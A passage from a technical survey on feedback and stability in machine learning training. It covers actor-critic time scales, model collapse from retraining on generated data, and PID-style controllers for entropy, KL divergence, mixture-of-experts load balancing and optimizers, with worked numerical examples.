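whatever policy produced the data. At γ = 0.99 the coefficient is about 0.245, so a slightly stronger penalty on the squared size of the output weights makes the left side safely negative. The normalization caps b, which off-policy data could otherwise make arbitrarily large.

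The theorem requires a sufficiently wide network, smooth activations, bounded weights and a decreasing learning rate. It applies to the update that evaluates a fixed policy. The penalty moves that update's fixed point. Normalization with a small penalty stabilized Baird's problem, and normalization alone was enough in all the other experiments.

The resulting algorithm, PQN, uses neither a target network nor a large store of old experiences. It matched the median Atari score of Rainbow, a much more complex descendant of DQN, in about a fiftieth of the training time, and reached human-level scores in 40 of 57 games. *Hadamax Encoding* (2025) builds on PQN.

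Two features besides normalization may contribute to PQN's stability. It bootstraps less than one-step Q-learning, and its data are less off-policy because they come from the current policy acting in many simulated environments at once. Removing normalization clearly lowered scores, while adding back a large replay buffer left the final score unchanged, which suggests that fresh data matter less than normalization. Many systems still use target networks, which *Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as a way to prevent the correlated changes in estimates and targets that can cause divergence.

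### Actor and critic on two time scales

An actor-critic method adds a second feedback loop around the critic's. When the actor changes, the correct values change too, and the critic has to track them. Two-time-scale analysis handles this by assuming that the actor learns much more slowly than the critic. Vivek Borkar published the general theorem in 1997, and Vijay Konda and Tsitsiklis applied the approach to actor-critic methods in 2000.

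In this theory, both learning rates decrease, and the actor's decreases faster. For example, at step k the critic's learning rate could be k^(−0.6) and the actor's k^(−0.9). After a million steps, the actor's learning rate is then about 63 times smaller than the critic's.

*Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (2026) restates the main condition that, if the actor is frozen, the critic must converge to a unique stable equilibrium that changes continuously with the actor. A slowly moving actor then learns as if the critic were always at its equilibrium, and it approaches the stationary points of that simpler system. The noise must also average out over time. Konda and Tsitsiklis also require the critic's features to include the directions in which the actor's log-probabilities can change, so that the critic's approximation errors do not bias the actor's gradient.

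By Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's theorem, a linear critic trained on on-policy data meets the main condition. An off-policy critic that diverges on its own fails that condition, so separate learning rates cannot stabilize it, just as they could not stabilize the undamped GAN.

Practical systems often keep the ratio of the learning rates fixed, so it matters how much slower the actor needs to be. A simple model gives an idea. Let x be the actor's distance from its best setting, and suppose that the actor corrects it at rate a, using a signal z that follows x through two lags of length τ. One lag could be the critic's own learning and the other a soft target network:

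dx/dt = −az, τ dy/dt = x − y, τ dz/dt = y − z

The poles satisfy

s(τs + 1)² + a = 0

or, multiplied out, τ²s³ + 2τs² + s + a = 0. All roots of such a cubic have negative real parts exactly when 2τ > aτ², that is, when aτ < 2. At the limit the poles are ±i/τ. At that frequency each lag delays the signal by 45° and the actor's own integration delays it by 90°, so the correction arrives half a cycle late and pushes in the wrong direction.

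| aτ | Slowest poles, times τ | Behavior |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | About −0.33, twice | Settles without oscillating |
| 1 | −0.12 ± 0.74i | Oscillation shrinks to 36% per cycle |
| 2 | ±i | Oscillation persists |
| 4 | 0.16 ± 1.31i | Oscillation doubles per cycle |

If both lags last 100 steps, a must stay below 0.02 per step for the loop to be stable, and below about 0.0015 to avoid oscillation. The actor therefore doesn't have to be infinitely slow, as the theorem assumes in the limit. With only one lag, the loop would be stable at any a, so the lag added by a target network can destabilize the actor's loop if the actor learns quickly, even though the target network steadies the critic. Testing the model on a real network would require measuring a and τ, and sampling would add noise.

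### Proofs for neural actor-critic methods

*Scaling Effects and Uncertainty Quantification in Neural Actor Critic Algorithms* (2026) gives the most recent convergence proof for neural networks. It analyses the equations that the networks follow as their width tends to infinity. The actor converges to a stationary point, and the critic's error shrinks in proportion to the exploration rate (the share of actions that the agent chooses at random).

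The proof uses the expected return, which the actor is trained to maximize, much like a Lyapunov function with its sign reversed. The expected return rises as the actor learns, apart from an error proportional to the exploration rate, and it cannot rise forever because it is bounded. The proof requires that exploration fade at a suitable rate and that a matrix describing how the actor network responds to training be positive definite. It does not show that the stationary point is a good policy. It also gives no safe learning rate for a network of ordinary width, because its convergence argument concerns the limiting equations.

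Results for finite training times still rely on simpler critics. *A Concentration Bound for Two-Timescale Actor-Critic Algorithm* (2026) assumes a linear critic and a long-run average reward. It gives a lower bound on the probability that the actor enters a safe region by a chosen time and stays there.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is an actor-critic method that Gallici and colleagues describe as the standard choice in practice, but it has no convergence proof for neural networks. It depends on extensive tuning and many implementation details. When training language models, engineers may also regulate the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its choices are.

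## Models trained on their own output

A generative model can produce its own training data, much as a critic that bootstraps helps to set its own targets. Text and images from current models end up on the web, where developers collect data for the next ones. Each round of retraining then applies a map from one model to the next, and the fixed points of this map may be stable or unstable.

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) describes "model collapse", the degeneration that training models on their own output can cause. The models first lose information about rare events, then drift towards a distribution that hardly resembles the original and often has much less variance.

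### A Gaussian refitted to its own samples

Suppose the model is a Gaussian that starts with the mean and variance of the real data, 0 and 1. Each round draws 100 samples from the current model, discards all earlier data and fits a new Gaussian by maximum likelihood, which copies the mean and variance of the samples. Samples lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the mean of the model that produced them, so their variance is on average 1% smaller than the model's. After 100 rounds, the expected variance is about 37% of the original.

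Most runs end up with less variance than this average, which a few high-variance runs pull up. The median variance after 100 rounds is only about 13%. The mean also drifts, so each run ends as a narrow peak in a random place. Averaged over runs, the variance and the squared error of the mean always add up to 1, so after 100 rounds the mean is typically about 0.8 from its starting point.

Dividing by 99 instead of 100 makes the variance estimate unbiased, so the expected variance stays at 1, but Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance of a single run still tends to zero with probability 1. Larger samples only delay this. When the estimate divides by the sample size n, the expected variance takes about n rounds to fall to 37% of its initial value.

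Now let fresh real data make up 10% of the samples in every round. If we ignore the drift of the mean, the expected variance v follows

vₜ₊₁ = 0.99(0.9vₜ + 0.1)

The multiplier on v is 0.891, and v settles near 0.91. Including the drift raises that settling value to about 0.95, because a mix of samples from two Gaussians is more spread out when their means differ. With a small share of real data, the model therefore permanently loses about 5% of the variance instead of collapsing completely.

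With unlimited samples, a model trained only on its own output would reproduce itself exactly. Every model would therefore be a fixed point, and the training loop would have a pole at 1, like an integrator. With finite samples, the loop accumulates sampling errors without correcting them. In the example, adding real data moves the pole for the mean from 1 to 0.9.

### How much real data is enough

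Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, extend this reasoning to other generative models. Each round maximizes the average log-probability of the real data plus λ times that of samples from the current model. Their theorem guarantees that retraining is stable near the best model if

λ(1 + Lε/α) < ½

The constants have the following meanings in this theorem:

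- λ is the number of synthetic samples per real sample.
- ε is the distance between the real data and the output of the best model in the class. It measures how far one would have to move probability, on average, to turn one into the other.
- α is the smallest curvature of the average log-probability at the best model, so it measures how firmly the real data pin down the parameters.
- L limits how much the curvature of the log-probability can differ between nearby data points.

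Each round eventually multiplies the distance from the best parameters by at most r/(1 − r), where r is the left side of the condition. With λ = 0.25 and Lε/α = 0.2, r is 0.3 and the multiplier is at most 0.43. Even if the best model matches the data perfectly, the condition requires λ < ½, so synthetic data must be less than a third of the total.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) removes that cap, which was an artifact of the earlier proof, by replacing the condition with λ < α/(2Lε), provided that Lε < α. For Lε/α = 0.1, the permitted share of synthetic data rises from 31% to 83%, and for a perfect model class any share below 100% is stable. Both results are local and assume unlimited samples. With finite samples, Bertrand and colleagues show only that the model probably stays near the best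 one.

They also fine-tuned image generators repeatedly on mixtures of real and generated images. Training on generated images alone made every model diverge. A diffusion model called EDM remained stable on CIFAR-10 at every mixture they tried, up to λ = 1, which is twice what their theorem allows. On small face images, the same kind of model was stable only for λ below 0.5, the theorem's limit. This match may be a coincidence, because they varied λ without measuring L, ε or α.

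**Models that change their data in other ways.** A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study retraining in such cases. Let ε now be how far the data move per unit change in the parameters, γ the smallest curvature of the loss, and β a bound on how fast its gradient changes with the data or the parameters. If each round finds the best model for the current data, the distance between any two models shrinks by at least the factor εβ/γ. Retraining therefore converges from any start if

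ε < γ/β

Perdomo and colleagues construct cases in which it fails at or above this limit. Their guarantee is global but requires a strongly convex loss, whereas the guarantee from Bertrand and colleagues requires suitable curvature only near the best model.

A model that estimates the mean of its own samples by least squares has ε = β = γ = 1, so its contraction factor is 1, exactly at the limit. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that when some share of the data is unaffected by the model, the contraction factor falls by that share. With 10% real data, it falls from 1 to 0.9, which is the pole found above.

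*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that retraining can also converge to the worst available model. For example, let a parameter x between −1 and 1 have the loss x²/2 − zx, where deploying x makes z equal to 0.8x. For a given z, the loss is lowest at x = z, so each round multiplies x by 0.8 and the model converges to zero. But a deployed model's actual loss is x²/2 − 0.8x² = −0.3x², which is highest at zero. Retraining converges there because each round treats the data as fixed and ignores how a different model would improve them.

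### Replacing data and accumulating it

Shumailov and colleagues tested collapse in OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, then had it continue each passage and fine-tuned the next generation on those continuations. Fine-tuning on the real text had lowered perplexity, roughly the number of words the model is choosing between, from 115 to 34. When later generations were trained without any original data, they report a loss of performance "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". By the fifth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church towers with text about translation into more than 100 languages.

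Keeping a random 10% of the original data led to only minor degradation. The runs that kept this data also trained for ten epochs instead of five, so the difference may not be entirely due to the data.

In those experiments, each synthetic dataset replaced the previous one. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues compared this replacement with accumulation, which keeps all earlier data and adds each new batch. They trained language models from scratch in every round, starting with TinyStories, a dataset of simple children's stories containing 470 million tokens. The table gives the loss on held-out stories. Sampling at temperature 0.3 makes likely words even likelier.

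| Model | Round 1 | Round 4, accumulated | Round 4, replaced | Round 10, replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9M parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| The same, temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| Llama 2, 126M parameters | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | not reported |

Every model collapsed under replacement, while accumulation lowered the loss slightly. The improvement does not show that synthetic stories contain useful new information, because models trained on accumulated data also took more training steps. In a separate test on a fifth of the stories, training for three epochs instead of one lowered the first-round loss from 2.56 to 1.99.

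The two protocols differ in how much weight they give to new errors. In linear regression, where Gerstgrasser and colleagues could calculate the error exactly, every round adds fresh noise. Replacement gives each round's noise full weight, so after n rounds the squared error is n times its first-round value. With accumulation, the i-th batch makes up 1/i of the data, so its noise adds only 1/i² to the squared error. The total is then

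1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

which never exceeds π²/6, about 1.64. After 100 rounds, the error has grown 100-fold with replacement and 1.6-fold with accumulation.

The larger dataset explains only part of this. If each round replaces all the data with a new set as large as the accumulated one would be, the sum becomes 1 + ½ + ⅓ + …, which reaches 5.2 after 100 rounds and has no upper limit. The language models behaved similarly, with a loss of 2.18 at round 4 for the 9M model. Faster growth alone would limit the error in theory, since a bound in *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) implies that doubling a purely synthetic dataset every round keeps the error below twice its initial value.

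**Biased sampling.** These formulas do not cover the runs at temperature 0.3, which have a systematic error as well as noise. For a Gaussian, sampling at temperature 0.3 multiplies the variance by 0.3. At round 4, 2.7% of the variance would remain with replacement and 41% with accumulation, where it would keep falling towards zero. The table's losses for accumulation stop at round 4, which is too early to tell a stable loop from a slow decline. Shumailov and colleagues generated text with beam search, which also favours likely continuations and may have sped up the collapse they observed.

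Accumulation did not fully prevent degradation in images either. In a variational autoencoder that generated faces, the test error kept rising slowly, and glasses and accessories became rare in its output.

**Fresh real data.** Accumulation limits the damage without repairing it. Later batches have too little weight to move the model far, so early errors remain. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, study what happens if each new batch also contains some real data that the developer cannot tell apart from the rest. For a Gaussian fitted to everything collected so far, they prove that the estimates converge to the true values exactly when this sum over all rounds is infinite:

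Σ (real share of the new batch) × (new batch's share of all data)

With batches of equal size, the second factor falls as 1/t, where t is the round number. The sum of 1/t is infinite, so any fixed share of real data is enough. Even a share that falls as 1/log t is enough, but one that falls as t^(−0.1) is not.

However, convergence can be extremely slow. If a share s of each batch is synthetic, round t corrects only about (1 − s)/t of the remaining error in the mean. When s is above one half, the squared error falls as t^(−2(1−s)). At s = 0.9, halving the squared error takes 32 times as many rounds. When s is below one half, the squared error falls as 1/t, as it would with real data alone. Detecting and removing synthetic data would therefore help most when synthetic data dominate, although the loop is stable even without this filtering.

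### Selection by people and verifiers

People rarely publish everything a model generates. Ferbach and colleagues assume that a person sees K outputs and picks one with probability proportional to eʳ, where the reward r measures how much people like the output. The next model trains on the picks. If K is very large, one round multiplies every output's probability by eʳ, and t rounds multiply it by e^(tr), before rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1.

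After t rounds of selection, the model has the same output distribution that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to fine-tune language models, would give with a penalty of weight 1/t for departing from the original model. Each additional round is therefore equivalent to reducing that penalty. If outputs with rewards 0 and 1 start out equally common, those with reward 1 make up 73% of the total after one round and 99.3% after five.

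For any K of at least 2, the average of eʳ serves as a Lyapunov function with its sign reversed. It rises every round by an amount at least proportional to the variance of eʳ, and it stops rising only when all outputs have the same reward. The loop therefore converges, but it loses all variety except among the top-rated outputs.

Ferbach and colleagues demonstrated this with an image model trained on CIFAR-10. In each round, the model generated 50,000 images, and the researchers kept 2,500 based on a classifier's confidence that the images showed airplanes. Over ten rounds, the output collapsed to airplanes. In another test, the reward was the classifier's confidence in any class, and the class proportions still became increasingly unequal. Mixing in real data, with λ = ½, kept the classes roughly balanced while the reward rose and then levelled off.

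An automatic verifier can stabilize the training loop at a point that reflects the verifier's own errors. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) analyses a Gaussian model with fixed variance, retrained only on samples that fall between two limits. The average update of the mean is a contraction with a single fixed point. By symmetry, that point is halfway between the limits, wherever the real data lie. If the true mean is 0 and the verifier accepts values from −1 to 3, the model settles around 1.

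Deliberately misleading selection is harder to counter. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports that adding a limited amount of real CIFAR-10 data failed to defend against it.

*Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) lets the reward vary between people and mixes in a fixed share *a* of reference data, which may be real. When K is very large, the relevant quantity for each output is Q, the average of eʳ over people. This average favours outputs that a few people rate very highly. An output that everyone rates 1 has Q = 2.7, while one that a fifth of people rate 3 and the rest rate 0 has Q = 4.8, despite its lower average rating.

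Selecting from K outputs can make an output up to K times as common in one round. A simple contraction argument therefore works only if K(1 − a) < 1, that is, if the reference data's share a exceeds 1 − 1/K. For an interface that shows four images, more than 75% of the data would have to come from the reference. Ferbach and colleagues need the same share to bound how far the model departs from the reference. As K grows, the required share approaches 100%.

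Yet the loop can converge with much less. Take two kinds of output with Q = 1 and Q = e, a very large K, and a reference that contains both equally and supplies 10% of the data. If p is the share of the better kind, one round gives

p → 0.05 + 0.9 × ep/(ep + 1 − p)

Models with p = 5% and p = 6% move to 16.3% and 18.3%, so the gap between them doubles, but both end up at 92%. Zhao and colleagues prove convergence for very large K by comparing the ratios of probabilities in two models instead of their differences. This measure of distance, the Hilbert projective metric, is unaffected by the rescaling that makes the update nonlinear.

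Without reference data, the loop also converges, but tiny changes in reward can change the result completely because the loop adds up reward differences over the rounds, as it does sampling errors. Two kinds of output with equal rewards keep their original proportions. If one has a reward advantage of 0.01, the odds in its favour grow by a factor of e¹⁰, about 22,000, in 1,000 rounds.

### Models that train on one another

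Models also learn from each other's output, so a model's error can return to it through other models. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (Wei, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) assigns each model a gain, which is an upper bound on how strongly retraining amplifies an error in its synthetic data. The entries of a matrix D are each model's gain multiplied by the share of synthetic data it takes from each of the other models. A fixed point is locally stable if the spectral radius of D is below 1.

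Suppose two models train on each other's output with gains of 2 and 0.4. Each trip around the loop shrinks an error to at most 0.8 of its previous size, so the pair is stable even though one model amplifies errors. For a larger network to pass the test, the product of gains and shares around every cycle must be below 1. The theorem does not prove that a fixed point exists.

Models that train on each other's output also become more alike. If two models train on different real data mixed equally with each other's output, and each matches its training mixture perfectly, the difference between their average outputs settles at a third of the difference between the averages of their real data. More tightly connected networks of models lose more of this diversity.

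Wei and colleagues fine-tuned two diffusion models and two flow models on CIFAR-10 in several such networks. As predicted, more synthetic data made the images worse and, in the connected networks, less diverse. They explained the results using D but did not use its spectral radius to predict which runs would fail. Shorter cycles reduced degradation on CIFAR-10 but could speed up instability in a test with simple synthetic data. After seeing these results, they suggested that which models form a cycle matters more than its length.

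### Language models that grade or teach themselves

In self-rewarding training, a language model writes several answers, grades them and learns from the grades. Weizhe Yuan and colleagues reported in 2024 that a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model improved over three such rounds. If the grades came from a fixed reward, selection theory would predict that scores rise until all answers score the same, and a plateau would show only that the reward no longer distinguishes between the answers. That proof of convergence does not apply to self-rewarding training, because the model's grading changes as it learns.

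*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* reports that the gains from refining answers without retraining also typically level off within a few iterations, and that models often fail to correct errors even when someone points them out. The plateau could come from a poor grader or from too little variety among the answers. Reinforcement learning can also reduce that variety through entropy collapse.

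Self-distillation trains each new model on the exact predictions of the previous one, so there is no sampling noise. According to Gerstgrasser and colleagues, Mobahi and colleagues showed in 2020 that repeating this eventually shrinks the predictions to zero. In linear regression with a penalty c on the squared weights, this happens because each round multiplies the part of the prediction along a direction by s/(s + c), which is less than 1, where s is the strength of the data in that direction. The multiplier is 0.9 when s = 9c and 0.5 when s = c.

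After three rounds, 73% of the strong pattern and 12.5% of the weak one remain. This can improve the model if the weak pattern is mostly noise. After 50 rounds, only 0.5% of the strong pattern remains. The loop is stable, but it converges to a model that predicts zero for everything, so the best model appears early and further training erases what it learned.

Learning from generated data can also preserve structure. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* finds that successive learners can settle on a structured dataset, although the result has not yet been extended to nonlinear networks.

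None of these language-model experiments tested a stability condition in advance. A test could start by training two slightly different models for one round, with enough generated data to make sampling noise negligible, and measuring whether the difference between their outputs grows. Repeating this with different shares of real data would estimate the share at which the loop becomes stable. Longer runs with shares above and below the estimate would then test it. Models the size of those trained on TinyStories would be small enough for a first attempt.

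## Feedback controllers that regulate training

The feedback loops described so far arise from training itself. Engineers can also add one by measuring a quantity during training and adjusting a setting to hold that quantity at a target. The damping that Xu and colleagues added to GANs is one example. A warm-up schedule is not a feedback loop, because it runs the same way whatever happens to the model.

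The usual design is a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, which responds to the gap between the measurement and the target, called the error. Proportional action corrects in proportion to the current error. Integral action corrects in proportion to the sum of past errors, so it grows for as long as the error persists. Derivative action opposes changes in the error, which reduces overshoot, as *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) explains.

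### A worked example

Let eₖ be the error at step k. Suppose that proportional action removes a share a of the error at each step, while something in the training run pushes it up by d:

eₖ₊₁ = (1 − a)eₖ + d

The error settles at d/a, where the correction cancels the push. With a = 0.5 and d = 0.02, that offset is 0.04. Stronger proportional action reduces the offset but cannot remove it, because zero error would produce no correction to cancel the push.

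Integral action of strength b adds a term with Iₖ, the sum of all errors before step k:

eₖ₊₁ = (1 − a)eₖ − bIₖ + d

The sum stops changing only when the error is zero, so there is no offset at any steady state. The poles are the roots of z² − (2 − a)z + (1 − a + b), and the loop is stable exactly when 0 < b < a and 2a < 4 + b.

With b = 0.1, the poles are at distance 0.77 from zero. Starting from the offset of 0.04, the error falls to 0.017 in five steps and almost to zero in ten. With b = 0.6, the distance is 1.05. The integral term keeps correcting errors that have already gone, so the error oscillates, and its amplitude grows by 47% in each cycle of about eight steps.

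Derivative action, which subtracts c(eₖ − eₖ₋₁), makes this loop stable again for any c between 0.2 and 0.9. When c is above 0.9, the error flips sign at every step and grows.

### Holding a language model's entropy steady

Reinforcement learning tends to make a language model's answers less varied, which can stop it from finding better ones. In *EntroPIC*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) use a proportional-integral controller to hold the model's average entropy per token at a target. They apply it to GRPO, a method that samples several answers to each question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average.

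Learning from above-average answers concentrates probability and lowers entropy, while learning from below-average ones raises it. EntroPIC multiplies the weight of above-average answers by 1 + α and that of below-average answers by 1 − α, where

α = (entropy − target) + 0.01 × (sum of earlier differences)

If entropy is too low, α is negative, so failures count more and successes count less. The final version reweights only tokens that the model gave a probability above 0.95, because this gave the steadiest training.

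To analyze stability, Yang and colleagues derive the same equation as in the worked example. Here a and b are the two gains, 1 and 0.01, each multiplied by C, which measures how strongly reweighting changes entropy. They assume that answers are either right or wrong, that each token choice has its own parameters, and that C stays constant, although none of these assumptions holds exactly in a language model.

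They prove that proportional control alone reaches the target in on-policy training, where every update uses answers from the current model. But the proof assumes that entropy would stay constant at α = 0, which means d = 0. In their on-policy experiments, entropy fell sharply without control, so proportional control alone should leave an offset there too.

For off-policy training, which reuses answers from a slightly older model, the theory includes a push and predicts an offset. The experiment matched this prediction, as only the version with integral action held entropy at the target. This is partly because the proportional term is limited. With a target of 0.1, entropy can be at most 0.1 too low, so the proportional term can change the weights by at most 10%. Any stronger correction has to build up in the integral term.

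The proofs also do not match the published rule and code, because they include the current error in the sum, while the rule and code use only earlier errors. As a result, the proofs omit the condition b < a, which the published rule needs for stability. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.6, the conditions in the proofs hold, but the published rule is unstable. The settings actually used avoid this problem because b is only 1% of a.

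The main experiments fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics problems. The on-policy runs each took about 2,000 steps and about 20,000 GPU-hours. NSR and AEC are competing methods of controlling entropy.

| Training | Method | Average accuracy on six benchmarks (%) | Solved in at least one attempt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy | GRPO | 55.2 | 73.2 |
| On-policy | NSR | 54.8 | 70.5 |
| On-policy | AEC | 56.9 | 75.2 |
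| On-policy | EntroPIC | 58.7 | 77.0 |
| Off-policy | GRPO | 49.3 | 69.4 |
| Off-policy | EntroPIC, proportional only | 52.2 | 72.2 |
| Off-policy | EntroPIC | 54.7 | 73.2 |

The on-policy figures come from each method's best checkpoint. In a separate comparison of targets after 2,000 steps, EntroPIC scored 57.4% with the same target, only half a point above AEC's best. Raising the target to 0.3 lowered average accuracy to 56.0% but increased the share of problems solved at least once from 72.5% to 75.5%. Engineers still have to find the best entropy for the controller to hold.

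EntroPIC also raised a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, Nemotron-1.5B, from 52.0% to 65.4%. Two other models trained from the same starting point reached 63.7% and 62.1%. This comparison doesn't include a run with the same training recipe but no controller, so it doesn't show how much entropy control contributed.

*Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes a different approach that includes adapting the limits on how far each update can change a token's probability. It also finds that the choice of 16-bit number format affects entropy, so the push d can depend on software details.

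### Keeping a model near its starting point

An older controller regulates the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the tuned model and the original, which measures how far their output probabilities differ. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, subtract a penalty from the reward in proportion to this divergence. Runs with the same penalty weight w but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore adjusted the weight during training:

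wₖ₊₁ = wₖ(1 + 0.1eₖ)

Here eₖ is the relative excess of the divergence over its target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2. Each update multiplies the previous weight, so the logarithm of w adds up past errors. This makes it integral control, which is why it can remove a constant offset. Ziegler and colleagues instead call it a proportional controller in log space.

They give no stability analysis, but the worked example suggests one. Suppose that, at a fixed w, each step closes a fraction a of the gap between the model's current divergence and its eventual divergence. Then b < a means that the controller must act more slowly than the model responds. The limit on eₖ helps because it keeps w from rising by more than 2% per update, so w needs at least 35 updates to double.

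Later projects did not always use the controller, and it did not remove the need for tuning. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) searched for a fixed weight and found the best results around 0.01 to 0.02. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) used adaptive control but still searched for the initial weight and discarded runs that ended with a divergence above 20. EntroPIC's experiments used no divergence penalty.

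### Balancing the load among experts

The clearest large-scale use of feedback control is in mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V4, where a router sends each token to the experts with the highest scores. Experts that receive more tokens learn faster and are then sent even more, so without intervention a few experts process most of the tokens. The traditional remedy is an auxiliary loss that penalizes uneven use, but its gradient competes with that of the language-modelling loss.

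*Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) introduced DeepSeek's alternative, which adds a bias to each expert's score when choosing experts. After every step, the bias rises by a fixed amount, typically 0.001, if the expert received less than its fair share of tokens, and falls by the same amount if it received more. Han and Zhong (2025) report in *A Theoretical Framework for Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* that DeepSeek used this rule to train its V3 and V4 models.

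The bias adds up past corrections, so this is integral control acting on the sign of the error. *Rethinking MoE Load Balancing as Feedback Control* (Hou and Yurtsever, 2026) compares it with ordinary integral control, whose corrections are proportional to the error.

Integral action alone works here because, for given scores, the load depends only on the latest bias. In a linear approximation, integral action multiplies the error by 1 − b at each step, so the loop is stable for b below 2, the same limit as for gradient descent on a parabola. Entropy, by contrast, is changed permanently by every correction, so a purely integral entropy controller would have a = 0 and could never satisfy b < a.

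Proportional control alone balances expert loads much less well than integral control. If the error without control is d, proportional control reduces it to d/(1 + a), where a is the loop gain. The loop is stable only for a below 1, so the error can at best be halved. Hou and Yurtsever tested both kinds of control on a model with 64 experts, measuring overload as the busiest expert's excess over its fair share. Overload was 6.08 without control, 2.86 with the best proportional gain and 0.40 with integral control. Larger proportional gains increased overload.

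When the integral gain was too high, the loop entered a lasting oscillation in which a single expert could receive every token in a step. The overloaded expert kept changing, so no expert was idle when loads were averaged over 2,000 steps. An engineer who looked only at these averages would have missed the instability.

*ID Balancing* (Jin, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested several controllers in models with up to 69.9 billion parameters. Its method combines error-scaled integral control with a term that acts only when an expert's imbalance is getting worse. The table shows an 18.9-billion-parameter model that sends each token to 3 of 768 experts.

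| Method | Worst overload | Average overload in the last 1,000 steps | Language-modelling loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary loss | 70.8 | 1.48 | 1.7527 |
| DeepSeek's rule | 211.2 | 0.73 | 1.7426 |
| Quantile balancing | 31.1 | 0.81 | 1.7432 |
| Integral only | 15.0 | 0.69 | 1.7431 |
| ID balancing | 15.3 | 0.70 | 1.7426 |

An overload of 211 means one expert received about 83% of all tokens. DeepSeek's rule responds slowly to such a spike because it makes the same small correction whatever the size of the error. Scaling the correction with the error accounts for nearly all the improvement, and the extra term adds little. Jin and colleagues call that term derivative action, but it is closer to one-sided proportional action, because they add it to the bias at every step and the changes in the error add up to the error itself.

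Other developers have chosen similar rules. Jin and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions, the rule in Meituan's LongCat-Flash reduces to the same integral control. *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026) also switched to corrections scaled by the error after DeepSeek's original rule failed to keep the load balanced.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 uses quantile balancing, which calculates the bias that would have roughly balanced the latest batch. This method gave the best balance in Jin and colleagues' test at 2.3 times the usual peak learning rate, so integral control is not always the most effective option.

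Han and Zhong prove that DeepSeek's rule eventually brings every expert's load close to its fair share and keeps it there, with an error of at most 63 tokens when there are 64 experts. The proof assumes that the router's scores never change and that the bias moves in extremely small steps. With the 262,144 tokens per batch in their experiments, each step would have to be below 0.000004, at least 250 times smaller than the 0.001 they used. They also analyse changing scores, but with steps that shrink over time, so the controller would respond slowly to changes in the data late in training.

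A controller can reach its load-balancing target and still harm the model. Hou and Yurtsever continued training a released model, OLMoE-1B-7B, on computer code. Integral control reduced overload from 5.83 to 0.90, but accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, ended at 46% instead of 50%. They suggest that the controller sent code to experts that held older knowledge, and that training on the code overwrote that knowledge.

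Jin and colleagues found that during continued training, their usual gains raised the loss, while freezing the biases left overload between 6 and 7 in a model with 768 experts. Gains 1,000 times smaller than usual reduced overload to 1.4 and kept the loss within 0.001 of the loss with frozen biases.

### Optimizers built as PID controllers

PID optimizers apply the same idea to the parameter update, treating the gradient as an error to drive to zero. *SPI-Optimizer* (2018) cites a version from 1995. Wangpeng An and colleagues introduced a PID optimizer for deep networks in 2018, and Chen and colleagues published another in 2024.

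*Based on What We Can Control Artificial Neural Networks* (2023) describes SGD as proportional control and SGD with momentum as proportional-integral control. Only the derivative term is then new. In the 2018 design, it is a running average of changes in the gradient:

Dₖ₊₁ = βDₖ + (1 − β)(gₖ − gₖ₋₁)

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + vₖ₊₁ − K Dₖ₊₁

Here v is the usual momentum velocity and K is the derivative gain. Both that paper and *An Improved Adaptive PID Optimizer with Enhanced Convergence and Stability* (2026) print the last term with a plus sign, which would add delay instead of damping if K is positive.

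Even this term is not entirely new. Let c = K(1 − β)/η. The optimizer's filter is then

Q(z) = [1 + c(1 − z⁻¹)]/(1 − βz⁻¹)

and at c = β this is exactly Nesterov's method. A PID optimizer therefore generalizes Nesterov momentum by making the strength of its correction adjustable.

The derivative term damps slow overshoot but amplifies gradients that flip sign at every step, including mini-batch noise. It therefore lowers the stability threshold on ηλ, which is 2(1 + β)/(1 + 2c) on a quadratic. At β = 0.9, the threshold falls from 3.8 without the derivative term to 1.36 at Nesterov's setting and 0.35 at c = 5.

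A fair test would compare a PID optimizer with Nesterov momentum and give both the same number of tuning runs. Beating heavy-ball momentum at one shared learning rate would be much weaker evidence for the PID optimizer. There is little reason to expect a gain at low learning rates, because the derivative term does not respond to a steady gradient and because heavy-ball and Nesterov nearly coincided at those rates in Lee and Lee's comparison.

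PID optimizers have also not displaced AdamW and Muon in the large runs described earlier.
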